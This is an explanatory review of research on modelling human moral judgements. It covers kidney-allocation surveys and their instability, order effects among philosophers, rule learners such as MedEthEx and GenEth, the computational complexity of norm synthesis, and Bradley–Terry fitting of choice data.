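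The interviews in *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* show more clearly what a fixed list of features leaves out. In 2024 the researchers took 20 members of the American public through three choices each about which patient should get a kidney. Many participants described rules of thumb. Some began by discarding features on which the patients hardly differed; one ignored a two-year gap in waiting time and decided by years of life gained. Others ranked the features and looked at the second only if the patients were close on the first, and others gave each patient a point for every advantage. Many said that weighing the features came closest to what they were doing, but they could say only which features mattered more, not by how much.

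Four participants counted waiting time only once it reached about five years, because the interviewers had told them that patients on dialysis live for five to ten years on average. A survey without that information might have produced a different function from the same people.

Participants also wanted information that the patient descriptions left out. Two thought that dependants mattered only if the dependants or the patient were young. Another would have prioritised a patient with one year to live over one who had waited ten years. Six of the 20 were unsure of their judgements, and some said that more information might change them. People who guess the missing details differently from one session to the next may change their answers even if their values stay the same.

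Four participants changed their minds during the interview. One said that working hours shouldn't matter, then used them as a sign of the patient's quality of life. Twenty interviews are too few to show how common any of this is, and people's explanations may not match what drove their choices. But the interviews do show that people can have reasons for changing an answer, which a survey that records only the choice will miss.

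### Allowing people to be undecided

The Moral Machine and most surveys of this kind offer no "undecided" option. In *Indecision Modeling*, McElfresh, Chan and colleagues (2020) tested whether this matters by giving two groups 15 choices between two patients who needed a kidney. The 60 people in the first group had to pick a patient, while the 62 in the second could also choose to flip a coin. Across all the pairs, the first group cast 751 votes for the more popular patient and 149 for the less popular one. The second group cast 581 and 74, and chose the coin flip 275 times.

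If people chose to flip a coin only when the patients seemed equal to them, each coin flip should count as half a vote for each patient. This gives the more popular patient 77% of the vote, but that patient got 83% in the group that had to choose. Leaving out the coin flips gives 89%, which is too high. If the two groups were otherwise alike, about seven in ten of the coin-flip answers would have been votes for the more popular patient had the coin not been an option. Many people who chose the coin therefore seem to have had a preference they did not want to act on.

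Letting people decline to choose can change what a search finds. McElfresh and colleagues describe two patients who need a kidney and differ only in that one has three drinks a week and the other has four. People overwhelmingly favoured the lighter drinker when they had to choose, but most flipped a coin when they were allowed to. A function fitted to the forced choices would learn to decide who gets the kidney based on one drink a week.

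The researchers also modelled why people might be undecided. In the simplest model, people flip a coin when the patients' scores are close:

P(coin) = e^λ / (e^λ + e^d + e^−d)

Here d is the difference between the two scores, and λ measures how readily the person turns to the coin. If λ is 1, the chance of a coin flip is 58% when the patients are level and 12% when they are 3 points apart. In other models, people flip a coin because both patients are deserving, because neither is, or because each is better in some respect. The researchers compared these models on 106 people who had each made 40 choices and used the coin at least once. The close-scores model predicted best for 29 people and the both-deserving model for 22. For another 30, the best predictor was a neural network, which does not explain the indecision. Each model was fitted to only 20 answers per person, so the classification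 of any one person is uncertain, but people probably don't all flip the coin for the same reason. Some may choose it because they think it is right to give both patients an equal chance. A survey could identify these people by offering "give them equal chances" and "I can't decide" as separate options.

*Who Gets the Kidney?* tested language models released in 2024 and 2025 and found that they rarely chose to flip a coin and disagreed much less than people did. Across 14 kidney choices, 17% of human answers went against the majority, compared with between 0.2% and 6% of each model's answers. The comparison is slightly unfair, because the human figure comes from many different people, while each model's figure comes from asking one model 60 times. Still, a researcher who used these models' answers in place of a survey would see far more agreement than exists among people.

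### Asking the same question again

If a survey asks each person once and the answers split 53 to 47, the population may have two firm camps, or everyone may be answering almost at random. Researchers can tell these apart only by asking the same people again. Data from the Moral Machine cannot distinguish them, because there are so many possible dilemmas that a visitor rarely sees the same one twice.

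Boerstler and colleagues designed their kidney surveys to measure how stable people's judgements are. They ran two studies, each with up to ten sessions over two weeks and 60 comparisons per session. The same six comparisons appeared in every session, once per session in Study One and twice in Study Two. The researchers shuffled the order of the features and swapped the patients from left to right to make repeated pairs harder to recognise. They recruited 30 people for Study One and 82 for Study Two, and analysed only those who gave at least 300 answers, which left 19 people in Study One and 52 in Study Two.

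Their measure of stability is the share of presentations in which a person picked their more frequent choice of the two patients, so it cannot fall below 50%. Even someone who tossed a coin all 20 times in Study Two would score about 59% on average, because the tosses usually wouldn't split evenly.

In Study Two, people gave their usual answer to the three controversial pairs 86% to 88% of the time, and to the three uncontroversial pairs at least 99% of the time. Only 5 of the 52 people gave the same answer every time to each of the six pairs. Participants were more consistent in Study One, which described the patients with four features instead of five. The only pair that clearly divided them had a stability of 90%. One of the controversial pairs in Study Two split people 53–47, and its stability was 86%. Most of the disagreement was therefore between people who each had a fairly consistent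 answer.

Carelessness doesn't explain much of the wavering. In Study Two, a window asked people to confirm each choice, and they went back less than 2% of the time. On the controversial pairs, people took longer over their unusual answers than their usual ones, such as 13.7 seconds versus 9.1 on the pair that split 53 to 47. The number of differences between the patients doesn't explain the wavering well either, because one uncontroversial pair differed on all five features and still had a stability of 99%.

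A better explanation for the wavering is that some choices are close calls. Boerstler and colleagues estimated each person's feature weights and found that people wavered more when the two patients' scores were close (a rank correlation of 0.54 between stability and the gap in scores). Part of this correlation comes from the method, because they estimated the weights from all of a person's answers, and wavering over a pair pulls its two estimated scores together. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem in a larger follow-up, *Moral Change or Noise?*, by estimating the weights only from pairs that they did not repeat. They still found more wavering on close calls. They analysed 404 people who had completed three to five sessions. On average, people changed their answers to a repeated pair 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the pair.

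### Small samples and changing answers

The repeated pairs cover only six of the millions of possible comparisons. For a broader test, Boerstler and colleagues trained a separate model on each person's data from each session and measured how often the predictions of two models of the same person matched across all possible comparisons. With random forests, the predictions matched 80.9% of the time in Study One and 79.6% in Study Two.

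Changes in people's answers may explain only part of this disagreement. Each model had only about 60 answers to learn from, and two samples of that size will produce somewhat different models even if the person is perfectly consistent. To measure this effect, the researchers also trained models on answers to the same questions from their simulated person, who consistently applies a ranked list of rules. These models agreed 88.3% of the time in Study One and 88.6% in Study Two. In Study Two, then, small samples and imperfect models can account for about 11 of the 20 percentage points of disagreement, and changing answers for the other 9.

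This division is approximate because it assumes that real people's rules are as easy to learn as the simulated person's. If they are harder, small samples explain more than 11 points. Boerstler and colleagues take the remaining gap as evidence that people change how they decide from one session to the next, but random slips around a fixed rule would also make the models disagree more. A better comparison would be a simulated person who follows the rules but makes mistakes at a realistic rate.

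The researchers were also surprised that people agreed with themselves only slightly more than with each other, by about six percentage points in Study Two. However, the comparison between people used models built from all of each person's sessions, which had up to ten times as much data as the models used to compare a person with themselves. With equal amounts of data, the gap would probably be wider.

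### Order effects among professional philosophers

Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, found that the order in which they presented moral dilemmas affected professional philosophers about as much as other people. They then tried to eliminate the effect. *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection* compared 497 people who had graduate degrees in philosophy with 921 other academics. Everyone judged two ways of saving five people from a runaway boxcar at the cost of one life. In one, the rescuer flips a switch to divert the boxcar towards one person. In the other, the rescuer pushes someone into its path or drops them there through a trapdoor.

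When the switch case came first, 24% of respondents rated flipping the switch and pushing someone as equally good or bad, compared with 45% when it came second. Among philosophy professors who specialised in ethics, the share who rated the switch case and the case paired with it equally rose from 26% to 56% when the switch came second. The effect was no smaller among philosophers who said they already had a stable opinion, or when the researchers made people wait 15 seconds and asked them to consider other versions of the case. Wording also affected how philosophers chose between a safe and a risky rescue programme. When the options were described by how many people would "die", 79% took the risk, but only 32% did when the options were described by how many would "be saved".

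The evidence that order affects judgements about general principles is weaker. In the 2012 study, the order of the cases also influenced whether philosophers accepted the doctrine of double effect, which holds that killing someone as a means is worse than killing them as a side effect. The later study did not replicate this. Daily Nous' *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments* (2021) reports that further studies have confirmed the effect on judgements about cases. Schwitzgebel (2015) suggests that philosophers' judgements may be too unstable to be a secure basis for theories.

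For a survey, the immediate remedy is to randomise the order, as the Moral Machine does. The order then adds random variation to the answers instead of pushing them all in one direction. Randomising does not show which order brings out a person's real view, or whether they have one.

### Noise around a settled view, or no settled view

If people have settled views but sometimes slip, researchers can average out the slips by repeating questions. If someone gives their settled answer 86% of the time and each slip is independent, the majority of five answers will be the settled one 98% of the time. But asking every question five times would leave room for only a fifth as many different cases, and a search can also average out slips across cases. It therefore makes sense to repeat only a few questions, mainly to measure how much people waver, which also limits how accurately any function can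 predict their answers.

Some people may waver because they are indifferent between the two patients. Their way of deciding is stable even though their answers are not, and a function that always favours one patient would misrepresent these people. The function should return a tie, or a probability near one half. But as Boerstler and colleagues point out, the patients are not indifferent to the outcome, so someone still has to decide how to break the tie.

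A third possibility is that people's views change. If people only made independent slips at a constant rate, two sessions a day apart would disagree as much as two sessions a week apart. Keswani and colleagues found that models of the same person agreed less as the time between sessions grew, but the correlation was weak (−0.12). For the 153 people whose answers and fitted models were both relatively unstable, a model trained on one session usually became less accurate as they answered more questions, which slips alone would not explain either. Other participants came to rely on fewer features over time. They may have worked out what mattered to them, in which case the search should give more weight to their later answers. Or they may have been tired, in which case their earlier answers are better evidence. Choices alone can't distinguish these explanations, so Keswani and colleagues recommend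 also asking people for their reasons.

More troublingly, the order effects suggest that people may have no view on some questions until someone asks, and that the way of asking helps create it. In that case, collecting more answers would only give a more precise estimate of how people respond to a particular survey. A researcher who treated that estimate as their moral view would be adding a normative assumption.

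None of these explanations has to hold for every case. Answers on the uncontroversial pairs were 99% stable, so people probably have some settled views about who should get a kidney. The doubt is about close calls, which a search needs most because they show where a person's preference switches from one patient to the other. A hospital would also most want a function's help with these cases. A search that treats every answer as equally firm will set a sharp cutoff among them, even where the people who answered had no sharp cutoff in mind.

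## Searching for explicit rules

Inductive logic programming learns if-then rules from examples and assumes that every example is labeled correctly. The user supplies positive and negative examples, and the program looks for a set of rules that is complete, meaning that it returns "true" for every positive example, and consistent, meaning that it returns "false" for every negative one. If people call the same action right on Monday and wrong on Tuesday, no set of rules can be both complete and consistent. The method therefore suits cases on which the judges agree, and the two best-developed moral systems that use it, MedEthEx and GenEth, start from verdicts that ethicists share.

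*Towards Ethical Machines Via Logic Programming* (2019) gives a small example from customer service. A trainer gives a program examples of answers to customers and labels some of them unethical. Every rule must have the form "an answer is unethical if …", and the designers allow three conditions: no evidence supports the answer, it spreads a false belief, or it exploits the customer's emotions. The program writes a rule that fits the first case and revises it whenever a new case doesn't fit. Because the program can consider only rules built from these three conditions, and none of them concerns price, no number of examples could teach it that overcharging is unethical.

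### Four medical cases

MedEthEx covers only the dilemma in which a competent adult has refused a treatment and the health worker who recommended it can either accept the refusal or try again to change the patient's mind. In *An Approach to Computing Ethics*, Anderson, Anderson and Armen (2006) score both options on three duties: preventing harm, improving the patient's life and respecting autonomy. Scores for harm and benefit run from −2 to +2. Accepting a fully autonomous refusal scores +2 on autonomy, accepting any other refusal scores +1, and trying again scores −1. With three levels of harm at stake, three of benefit and two of autonomy, there are 18 possible cases.

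The researchers trained the program on four of them. The numbers in each row are the better option's scores minus the other option's.

| Refused treatment and reason | Better option | Harm | Benefit | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Life-saving antibiotic, on long-standing religious grounds | Accept | −4 | −4 | +3 |
| Drug that only eases symptoms, because of untrue rumours | Accept | 0 | −2 | +2 |
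| Chemotherapy that would add a few months, because the patient denies having cancer | Try again | +2 | +2 | −2 |
| Simple surgery on a large facial growth, probably out of depression | Try again | 0 | +4 | −2 |

MedEthEx learned four clauses from these cases. Under them, the health worker should try again if the refusal is not fully autonomous and accepting it would either allow some harm or deprive the patient of a large benefit. The clauses also settle the other 14 cases. Anderson and colleagues think this supports W. D. Ross's view that the duty not to harm is stronger than the duty to do good. But the verdicts came from an ethicist on the team and a textbook on medical decisions, so the result mainly shows that those verdicts fit Ross's view.

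The program covered the other 14 cases because it makes each clause as general as it can without covering a negative example. Anderson and colleagues admit that some of this generalization is speculative, and they expect later cases to correct it, in the spirit of reflective equilibrium.

### How GenEth builds a principle

*GenEth* (Anderson and Anderson, 2014) applies the same approach to any dilemma between two actions. It represents each action as a list of integers, one per duty, which are positive if the action satisfies the duty and negative if it violates it. A case is the difference between two such lists. Subtracting the worse action's list from the better action's list gives a positive case, and subtracting in the opposite order gives a negative case.

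A principle p(a₁, a₂) is true when action a₁ is ethically preferable to action a₂. It consists of clauses joined by "or", and each clause sets a lower bound v on the difference Δ for every duty:

p(a₁, a₂) = (Δ₁ ≥ v₁ and Δ₂ ≥ v₂ and …) or (Δ₁ ≥ v₁′ and Δ₂ ≥ v₂′ and …) or …

The main example is a car that can take control from its driver. In Case 1, an object is ahead and the driver moves into a clear lane. The ethicist names three duties: preventing a collision, staying in lane and respecting the driver's autonomy. Taking control scores (1, −1, −1) and leaving the driver alone scores (1, −1, 1). The ethicist prefers to leave the driver alone, so the positive case is the second score minus the first, (0, 0, 2), and the negative case is the reverse, (0, 0, −2).

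Scores so far run from −1 to 1, so differences run from −2 to 2. GenEth starts with one clause whose bounds are (−2, −2, −2), which every case satisfies, including the negative one. The program then raises the bounds until the negative case fails. Raising the bound on autonomy to −1 is enough, so the principle after one case is "autonomy ≥ −1".

In Case 2, the driver keeps drifting in and out of the lane with nothing ahead. Taking control scores (1, 1, −1) and leaving the driver alone scores (1, −1, 1). This time the ethicist prefers to take control. The old principle gets both the positive case, (0, 2, −2), and the negative case, (0, −2, 2), wrong.

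GenEth starts again from (−2, −2, −2). Raising the lane and autonomy bounds to −1 excludes both negative cases but also the positive Case 2. The program therefore adds another clause, again with the lowest possible bounds, and raises its lane bound to 1. That clause covers Case 2 but neither negative case. The principle is now "lane ≥ −1 and autonomy ≥ −1, or lane ≥ 1".

Four more cases follow. In Case 3 the driver is speeding to take a passenger to hospital, which brings in two new duties, keeping to the speed limit and preventing imminent harm to people. The existing principle already gives the right answer. In Case 4 the driver starts to brake for a bale of hay with another vehicle close behind, and the ethicist needs a wider scale, from −2 to 2, for harm and for collisions. Case 5 is a driver far over the limit for no apparent reason. In Case 6 the driver is about to hit a pedestrian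 and has not braked. The final principle prefers one action to another if any of these clauses holds:

- staying in lane ≥ 1
- preventing collision ≥ 1
- preventing harm ≥ 1
- keeping to the speed limit ≥ 1 and preventing harm ≥ −1
- staying in lane, autonomy, keeping to the speed limit and preventing harm all ≥ −1

It covers all six positive cases and none of the six negative ones. Anderson and Anderson acknowledge that so few cases cannot include everything an assisted-driving system might face.

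### A conflict outside the six cases

None of the six cases requires a choice between staying in lane and keeping a person safe. Suppose action A keeps the car in its lane and seriously harms someone, while action B leaves the lane and harms nobody. On the paper's scales, A scores +1 for lane and −2 for preventing harm, B scores −1 and +2, and their other scores are equal. Anderson and Anderson do not work through this case, but their principle is explicit enough for anyone to do so.

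A leads B by 2 on lane, and B leads A by 4 on harm. The lane clause requires only a lead of 1 on lane, so the principle ranks A above B. The harm clause requires only a lead of 1 on harm, so the principle also ranks B above A. The principle therefore contradicts itself on the first conflict of this kind, even though it fits every training case.

The problem arises because the clauses are too permissive. Three of the five are satisfied by a one-point lead on a single duty, however badly the action does on the others, because no training case penalised this. The scales allow 18,225 combinations of differences on the five duties, and in 12,995 of them (71%) the principle ranks each action above the other. Many of these combinations would rarely occur on a road, and some are near-ties, but swerving to miss a pedestrian is a realistic case.

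One might read a double preference as a tie, since GenEth's starting principle, which is true of every pair, is meant to represent all actions as equally good. The principle would then rank a serious injury and a change of lane equally. It also fails to order three actions consistently. Suppose action C stays in lane and scores +1 for preventing harm. The principle then makes A at least as good as B and B at least as good as C, but not A at least as good as C. The resulting ordering is therefore not transitive, although Anderson and Anderson intend a principle to define a transitive one.

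Adding the conflict as a seventh case, with B as the right answer, would remove the contradiction. The smallest change that works is to add "preventing harm ≥ −3" to the lane clause. But if the gap in harm is 3 instead of 4, the contradiction returns, and the ethicist has to notice that too. MedEthEx avoids the problem because it has only 18 cases, and running its four clauses over all of them in both directions produces no contradiction.

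### Rules or scores

A function that scores each action cannot rank A above B and B above A, and the axioms behind statistical models of choice also exclude such contradictions. The Andersons still rejected the simplest scoring function, a weighted sum of the duties, because they had proved that it could not match the ethicists' verdicts.

The four medical cases are enough to show this. Let h, b and a be the weights on harm, benefit and autonomy. The antibiotic case requires 3a > 4h + 4b, and the chemotherapy case requires h + b > a. Together they give 3a > 4a, so a must be negative. But the symptom-relief case requires a > b and the surgery case requires 2b > a, so b must be positive, and therefore a must be too. No weights satisfy all four cases. In the ethicist's judgments, a fully autonomous refusal outweighs death, but a slightly less autonomous one does not outweigh a few months of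 life. A single multiplier for autonomy cannot produce so large a jump.

The proof rules out scores that use fixed multipliers, but not all scores. For example, accepting a refusal could earn 20 points if the refusal is fully autonomous and 3 if it is not. Trying again could earn 5 points for preventing some harm or 6 for preventing severe harm, plus 1 point for a modest benefit or 4 for a large one. This score reproduces all 18 of MedEthEx's verdicts and cannot produce contradictory verdicts. The medical cases are therefore a reason to avoid fixed multipliers, but not to prefer rules to scores.

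Anderson and Anderson prefer explicit rules for other reasons. Rules make a verdict explainable, because the program can show which clause decided the matter and which case produced that clause. They judge support vector machines, a statistical method that can also handle non-linear patterns, to have almost no explanatory power. They add that rule learning works better with few examples, and that a decision tree built from the same driving cases covered fewer new cases and was harder to read.

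These are real advantages, although an explanation can be no better than the rule it relies on. In the conflict between lane and harm, the program could justify A by citing the drifting driver and B by citing the pedestrian. But anyone can find that conflict by working through the five clauses by hand, whereas the same flaw in a large neural network might go unnoticed until the car encountered such a situation.

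### What the ethicist supplies

GenEth starts with no information about which features matter in a dilemma. The ethicist names them, decides to what degree each is present, and says which action is better. In the hospital case, the ethicist scores letting the driver speed as +1 for preventing harm. Someone who worried more about other road users might have scored it −1. A person has therefore decided that the case is about saving a passenger before the program starts to learn, and John McDowell would regard that decision as most of the moral judgment the case requires.

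MedEthEx requires a similar decision, because its rule depends on whether a refusal is fully autonomous. The researchers count the religious objector's refusal as fully autonomous, but not the refusal of the patient who denies having cancer. Although many people would agree, the rule does not help with a patient whose religious belief looks to the doctor like a delusion.

GenEth's way of handling disagreement gives the ethicist still more influence. If two cases have identical scores but opposite verdicts, the program reports a contradiction. On the assumption that both verdicts are correct, the cases must differ in some way, so the ethicist adds a feature or widens a scale until their scores differ. This can be valuable because it forces people to say what distinguishes cases they judge differently. But it removes the contradiction just as well when one verdict is mistaken, since there is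 nearly always some difference to name. A good fit to the training cases is therefore partly a product of the procedure.

Anderson and Anderson reply that they want the core of ethical decision-making, and that other parts of the system should handle time and probability. This division is reasonable if people agree more readily about the features than about the verdicts. In a car, though, another component would have to turn camera images into a number for "imminent harm to persons", and the principle would not cover any moral judgement made in setting that number.

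### The Ethical Turing Test

To evaluate GenEth, Anderson and Anderson adapted Alan Turing's idea of comparing a machine's answers with a person's. They gave five ethicists 28 multiple-choice questions about medication reminders, refused treatment, search and rescue, and assisted driving. In 123 of the 140 answers (88%), the ethicist chose the action that followed from GenEth's principle.

One of the five was the project's own ethicist, who agreed with the principle on every question. The other four disagreed with it on three, three, four and seven questions, so they agreed in 95 of 112 answers, or 85%. All five ethicists agreed with the principle on 17 questions, and a majority did on the other 11. They disagreed most about patients refusing treatment, the dilemma for which the Andersons had built MedEthEx.

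About 60% of the questions were training cases. The principle fits those by construction, so an outside ethicist who agrees with it on them is agreeing with the verdicts used to train it. That agreement suggests that the project's ethicist was not eccentric, but it is little evidence that the principle extends correctly to new cases. In assisted driving, only two of the eight questions were new: a driver slightly over the speed limit, and a driver who brakes for a bale of hay with nobody behind. Neither makes the car choose between staying in its lane and avoiding a person. The 28 questions are also too few to put a tight limit on the error rate.

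Anderson and Anderson expect that rewording the questions to bring out the ethical features more clearly would raise agreement. It probably would, but by steering the ethicists towards the features the principle already uses.

### Choosing whole sets of norms

MedEthEx and GenEth compare two actions in one kind of dilemma. Other researchers search for sets of norms, which are the obligations, permissions and prohibitions that govern many people or programs at once. They start from values such as civility or equality and look for the set that best promotes those values.

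Serramia, Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues (2023), in *Encoding Ethics to Compute Value-Aligned Norms*, treat this as an optimisation problem. For each value v and action, a person supplies two numbers between −1 and 1: α⁺ for how praiseworthy it is to perform the action and α⁻ for how praiseworthy it is to skip it. An obligation to perform the action promotes v by (α⁺ − α⁻)/2. A prohibition promotes it by the negative of that amount, and a permission by some fraction of it, which the designer chooses. The alignment of a set of norms N is then

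alignment(N) = Σ promotion(v, n) × weight(v), summed over every norm n in N and every value v

The running example concerns people who find litter in their path. It uses two values, civility, which has a weight of 2 because it ranks higher, and timeliness, which has a weight of 1. A permission counts as much as an obligation in this example.

| Norm | Civility | Timeliness | Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
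| Must clean up litter in one's path | 0.4 | −0.5 | 0.3 |
| Must clean up all litter in sight | 0.5 | −1 | 0 |
| May kick litter out of one's path | −1 | 1 | −1 |

These norms are incompatible or redundant with each other, so the best set contains only the first. When there are more norms, the program gives each one a variable that is 1 if the set includes it and 0 if not, adds a constraint for each pair that cannot appear together, and passes the problem to a standard solver.

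The answer depends heavily on the weights. If timeliness ranked above civility and their weights were swapped, permission to kick litter aside would score 1 and win. Serramia and colleagues say there is no universal way to turn a ranking into weights, and different weights can change the answer even when the ranking stays the same. If civility counted for 1.2 instead of 2, it would still rank above timeliness, but every norm in the table would score below zero and the best choice would be no norm. Choosing the weights therefore adds a normative assumption that isn't in the ranking, about how much more people care about one value than another.

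The researchers also applied the method to the 2017 European Values Study, with religion and permissiveness as the values. For Sweden and the Czech Republic, it recommended permitting adoption by homosexual couples and permitting divorce when justified. For Albania, it recommended prohibiting both. They weighted religion by the share of respondents who called religion important and permissiveness by the share who called it unimportant, and took the judgements for each value from the same group's answers. Adding up the groups' average answers, weighted by group size, gives the average answer of the whole population, so the method recommends whatever the average respondent favours, and sorting the answers by value doesn't change the result. For adoption, the survey asked whether homosexual couples are as good parents as other couples, which is not quite the same as whether the law should let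 them adopt.

Serramia and colleagues present the survey as an illustration. They acknowledge that their method is limited because someone must already know the society's values and supply the candidate norms.

### Judging norms by their results

Montes and Sierra (2022), in *Synthesis and Properties of Optimally Value-Aligned Normative Systems*, object that earlier work by Serramia's group took for granted which values a norm supports. They instead judge norms by what happens in a simulation. Their model society has 200 agents with random initial wealth, ten of whom always try to evade tax. The norms have twelve adjustable numbers: a tax rate for each fifth of the population from poorest to richest, each fifth's share of the money paid back, the chance of catching an evader, and the fine.

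A genetic algorithm searches for the best settings by keeping a population of norm systems. Each system's alignment is the society's final score, averaged over many simulated runs. The algorithm draws two systems at random and selects the one with the higher alignment, then repeats this to find a partner. It blends the numbers of the two winners to create new systems, which replace all but a few of the best systems in the old population.

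That score requires a formula for each value. Montes and Sierra measure equality as 1 − 2G, where G is the Gini index, a standard measure of inequality that is 0 when everyone has the same wealth. They measure fairness as 2E − 1, where E is the share of evaders who end up in the poorest fifth. To combine the two values, they multiply the scores, with an adjustment so that two negative scores do not make a positive one.

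Suppose a run ends with 190 agents holding 100 units each and the ten evaders holding 99 each. Equality scores 0.999 and fairness scores 1, although losing one unit is hardly a punishment. Perhaps no setting of the taxes would lead exactly there, but a search that found one could barely improve its score. Montes and Sierra call such measures proxies and give the designer full responsibility for choosing them. The designer also chooses how to combine the scores. Multiplying them is one option; *Multi-Value Alignment in Normative Multi-Agent System* (Riad, de Carvalho and Golpayegani, 2023) instead uses evolutionary algorithms that pursue several objectives at once.

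Morales, Wooldridge and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesising Evolutionarily Stable Normative Systems*, search for norms that agents have an interest in keeping, because a well-aligned norm achieves little if nobody follows it. In their example, two cars meet at a junction. A car gets 1 for driving on while the other stops, 0.7 for stopping, and 0 if both drive on and crash. If everyone gives way to the right, each car averages 0.85. A driver who never gives way would average only 0.5 among them, so the norm is stable. If everyone always gives way, each car gets 0.7, but a driver who never does would get 1, so that norm collapses.

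Giving way to the left and giving way to the right are equally stable, so this criterion gives no reason to choose one over the other. The choice hardly matters for traffic, but in other settings a stable norm could be bad, because stability measures only what each agent gains by complying.

Some systems keep searching for rules after the agents start interacting. IRON, reviewed in *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026), writes norms while the system runs and tries to keep only those needed for coordination. Values can shift as well as behaviour, and *Guiding Sociotechnical Systems toward Value-Norm Equilibrium* (Ajmeri, De Vos and colleagues, 2026) describes keeping the two aligned as an open challenge.

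### How hard it is to find a norm in data

A designer who wants to prevent collisions can't just forbid them, because drivers don't directly control whether they collide. But if the collisions in the data always happen at very high speed, a norm against speeding may prevent them. In *The Complexity of Data-Driven Norm Synthesis and Revision*, Dell'Anna, Alechina and colleagues (2021) study how hard it is for a computer to find such norms.

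The data are traces, each a sequence of states that ends well or badly. A prohibition has three parts: a condition that triggers it, a forbidden state, and a deadline after which it lapses. "After entering a school zone, do not exceed 30 until you leave it" has this form. The search must find a prohibition that agents break in every bad trace and in no good one. Each of the three parts can be any set of states, so even ten distinct states allow 8¹⁰ combinations, or about a billion.

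Dell'Anna and colleagues prove that deciding whether a suitable norm exists is NP-complete. A problem is in NP if a computer can check a proposed solution quickly, meaning in time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. A problem in NP is NP-complete if a quick method for solving it would give a quick method for solving every problem in NP.

The proof encodes 3SAT, a standard NP-complete problem, as a norm synthesis problem. An instance of 3SAT is a list of clauses such as "x₁ is true, or x₂ is false, or x₃ is true", and the task is to find truth values that satisfy them all.

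1. There are two special states, s and t, and a bad trace (s, t). Together with some short good traces, it forces s to be the condition and t to be the forbidden state.
2. Each variable xᵢ gets two states, uᵢ for "true" and vᵢ for "false". Further traces force exactly one of them to be a deadline state, and that choice stands for the variable's truth value.
3. Each clause becomes a good trace. The clause above becomes (s, u₁, v₂, u₃, t). Since t follows s, the trace breaks the norm unless a deadline comes between them, so at least one of the three middle states must be a deadline. That is the same as saying that at least one part of the clause is true.

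A norm that sorts all the traces correctly therefore exists exactly when the clauses have a solution. Similar proofs cover obligations, sets of norms, and repairing an existing norm with as few changes as possible.

NP-completeness does not by itself show that the search needs exponential time. The Exponential Time Hypothesis, which said that 3SAT has no subexponential algorithm, would have implied this for the worst cases of obligation synthesis, because the number of traces in Dell'Anna and colleagues' proof for obligations grows only in proportion to the number of variables and clauses. But in October 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each announced that one of their AI models had disproved the hypothesis, according to The Standard's *Shock, vindication, regret* (2026). A version of OpenAI's proof also passed a check in Lean, a language in which a computer verifies every step. This version gives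 a slightly weaker time bound than the paper but still refutes the hypothesis, according to Root.cz's *OpenAI zveřejnila důkaz vyvracející hypotézu exponenciálního času*. UA.News' *OpenAI presents three claimed scientific results* reports that OpenAI's algorithm also counts the solutions of a 3SAT problem in subexponential time. The algorithm is still not polynomial, as Root.cz points out, so nobody yet knows whether norm synthesis has a quick general method. Its worst cases may also be rare in practice.

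A faster algorithm would not find the right rule if the language of norms cannot express it. Dell'Anna and colleagues give a good trace (s₁, s₂, s₃) and a bad trace (s₁, s₁, s₂, s₃) that no norm of their form can distinguish. Suppose s₁ is an ambulance waiting at a junction, and that waiting for one moment is harmless but waiting for two causes a death. These norms cannot express the difference, because they can refer to which states occur and in what order but not to how long a state lasts. The designer would have to realise that waiting time matters and then add a state for "has already waited".

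## Fitting statistical models to moral choices

A rule learner such as GenEth needs verdicts that the judges agree on. In a survey, people disagree with each other and sometimes give inconsistent answers themselves. Statistical models allow for this by predicting how often people choose an option, so they can fit a 63–37 split without treating it as a contradiction.

### The Bradley–Terry model by hand

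The Bradley–Terry model gives each option i a positive number pᵢ and sets

P(i over j) = pᵢ / (pᵢ + pⱼ)

This is the formula from the first section in another form. The score there is the logarithm of p, so a difference between two scores corresponds to a ratio between two values of p.

*Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values* illustrates the fit with three imaginary patients. For each pair, 100 people choose who gets the kidney. 63 choose a over b, 72 choose a over c, and 58 choose b over c. Only the ratios between the p values matter, so we can set p_a to 1. The first result then gives 1 / (1 + p_b) = 0.63, so p_b is 0.59. The second result gives a p_c of 0.39. These two values predict that 0.59 / (0.59 + 0.39), or 60%, will choose b over c, but only 58% did.

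With only two free numbers, the model cannot fit all three results exactly. The usual compromise is maximum likelihood, which picks the values that make the observed answers most probable. For this model, those values make each patient's predicted total of votes equal the actual total. Patient a won 135 votes, b won 95 and c won 70. With p_b at 0.57 and p_c at 0.40, the model matches these totals by predicting 64 votes for a over b, 71 for a over c and 59 for b over c.

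### Kidney weights that only break ties

The researchers then fitted the model to real answers from 289 people, who each compared all 28 pairs of eight patient profiles. The profiles combined age (30 or 70), drinking before diagnosis (one drink a month or five a day) and health (no other major problem, or skin cancer in remission).

One fit gave every profile its own value of p. A healthy 30-year-old who rarely drank got 1, the same patient with cancer in remission got 0.24, and a 70-year-old heavy drinker with cancer got 0.003. A second fit used one multiplier per attribute: about 0.29 for cancer, 0.13 for heavy drinking and 0.09 for being 70. Multiplying all three gives 0.003 for the last patient, as in the first fit, and both fits rank the eight profiles in the same order. The paper's table seems to list the second fit's results beside the wrong profiles, but the correct matches can be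 worked out by multiplying the attribute values.

The values 1 and 0.24 mean that about 81% of people would choose the first patient over the second, not that saving the first is four times as important. The researchers also never asked respondents whether two patients with one profile should come before three with another. They therefore used the weights only to break ties. Their program first finds the largest number of transplants that the pool allows, ignoring the profiles. Among the plans with that many transplants, it then picks the one with the highest total weight.

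In simulations of five years of matching, the standard program found a kidney for about 62% of patients, whatever their profile. The weighted program helped the same share overall, but it matched patients with the top profile nearly twice as often as those with the bottom one. Almost all of the change affected pairs with hard-to-match blood types, such as those with a type O patient.

When the researchers replaced the weights with evenly spaced ones between 1 and 0.993, in the same order, the program matched each profile about as often as before. In this use, then, an error in a weight matters little unless it changes the ranking.

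### One model per voter

A single set of weights describes the crowd as a whole but doesn't show who disagrees with whom. In *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017) instead learned a model for each person and then merged the models. They used 18.3 million Moral Machine choices from 1.3 million people. Each outcome had 23 features, such as the number of girls or dogs who would die and whether the pedestrians were crossing legally.

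If a voter's weights are β, the voter chooses outcome x over outcome z with probability

P(x over z) = Φ(β · (x − z))

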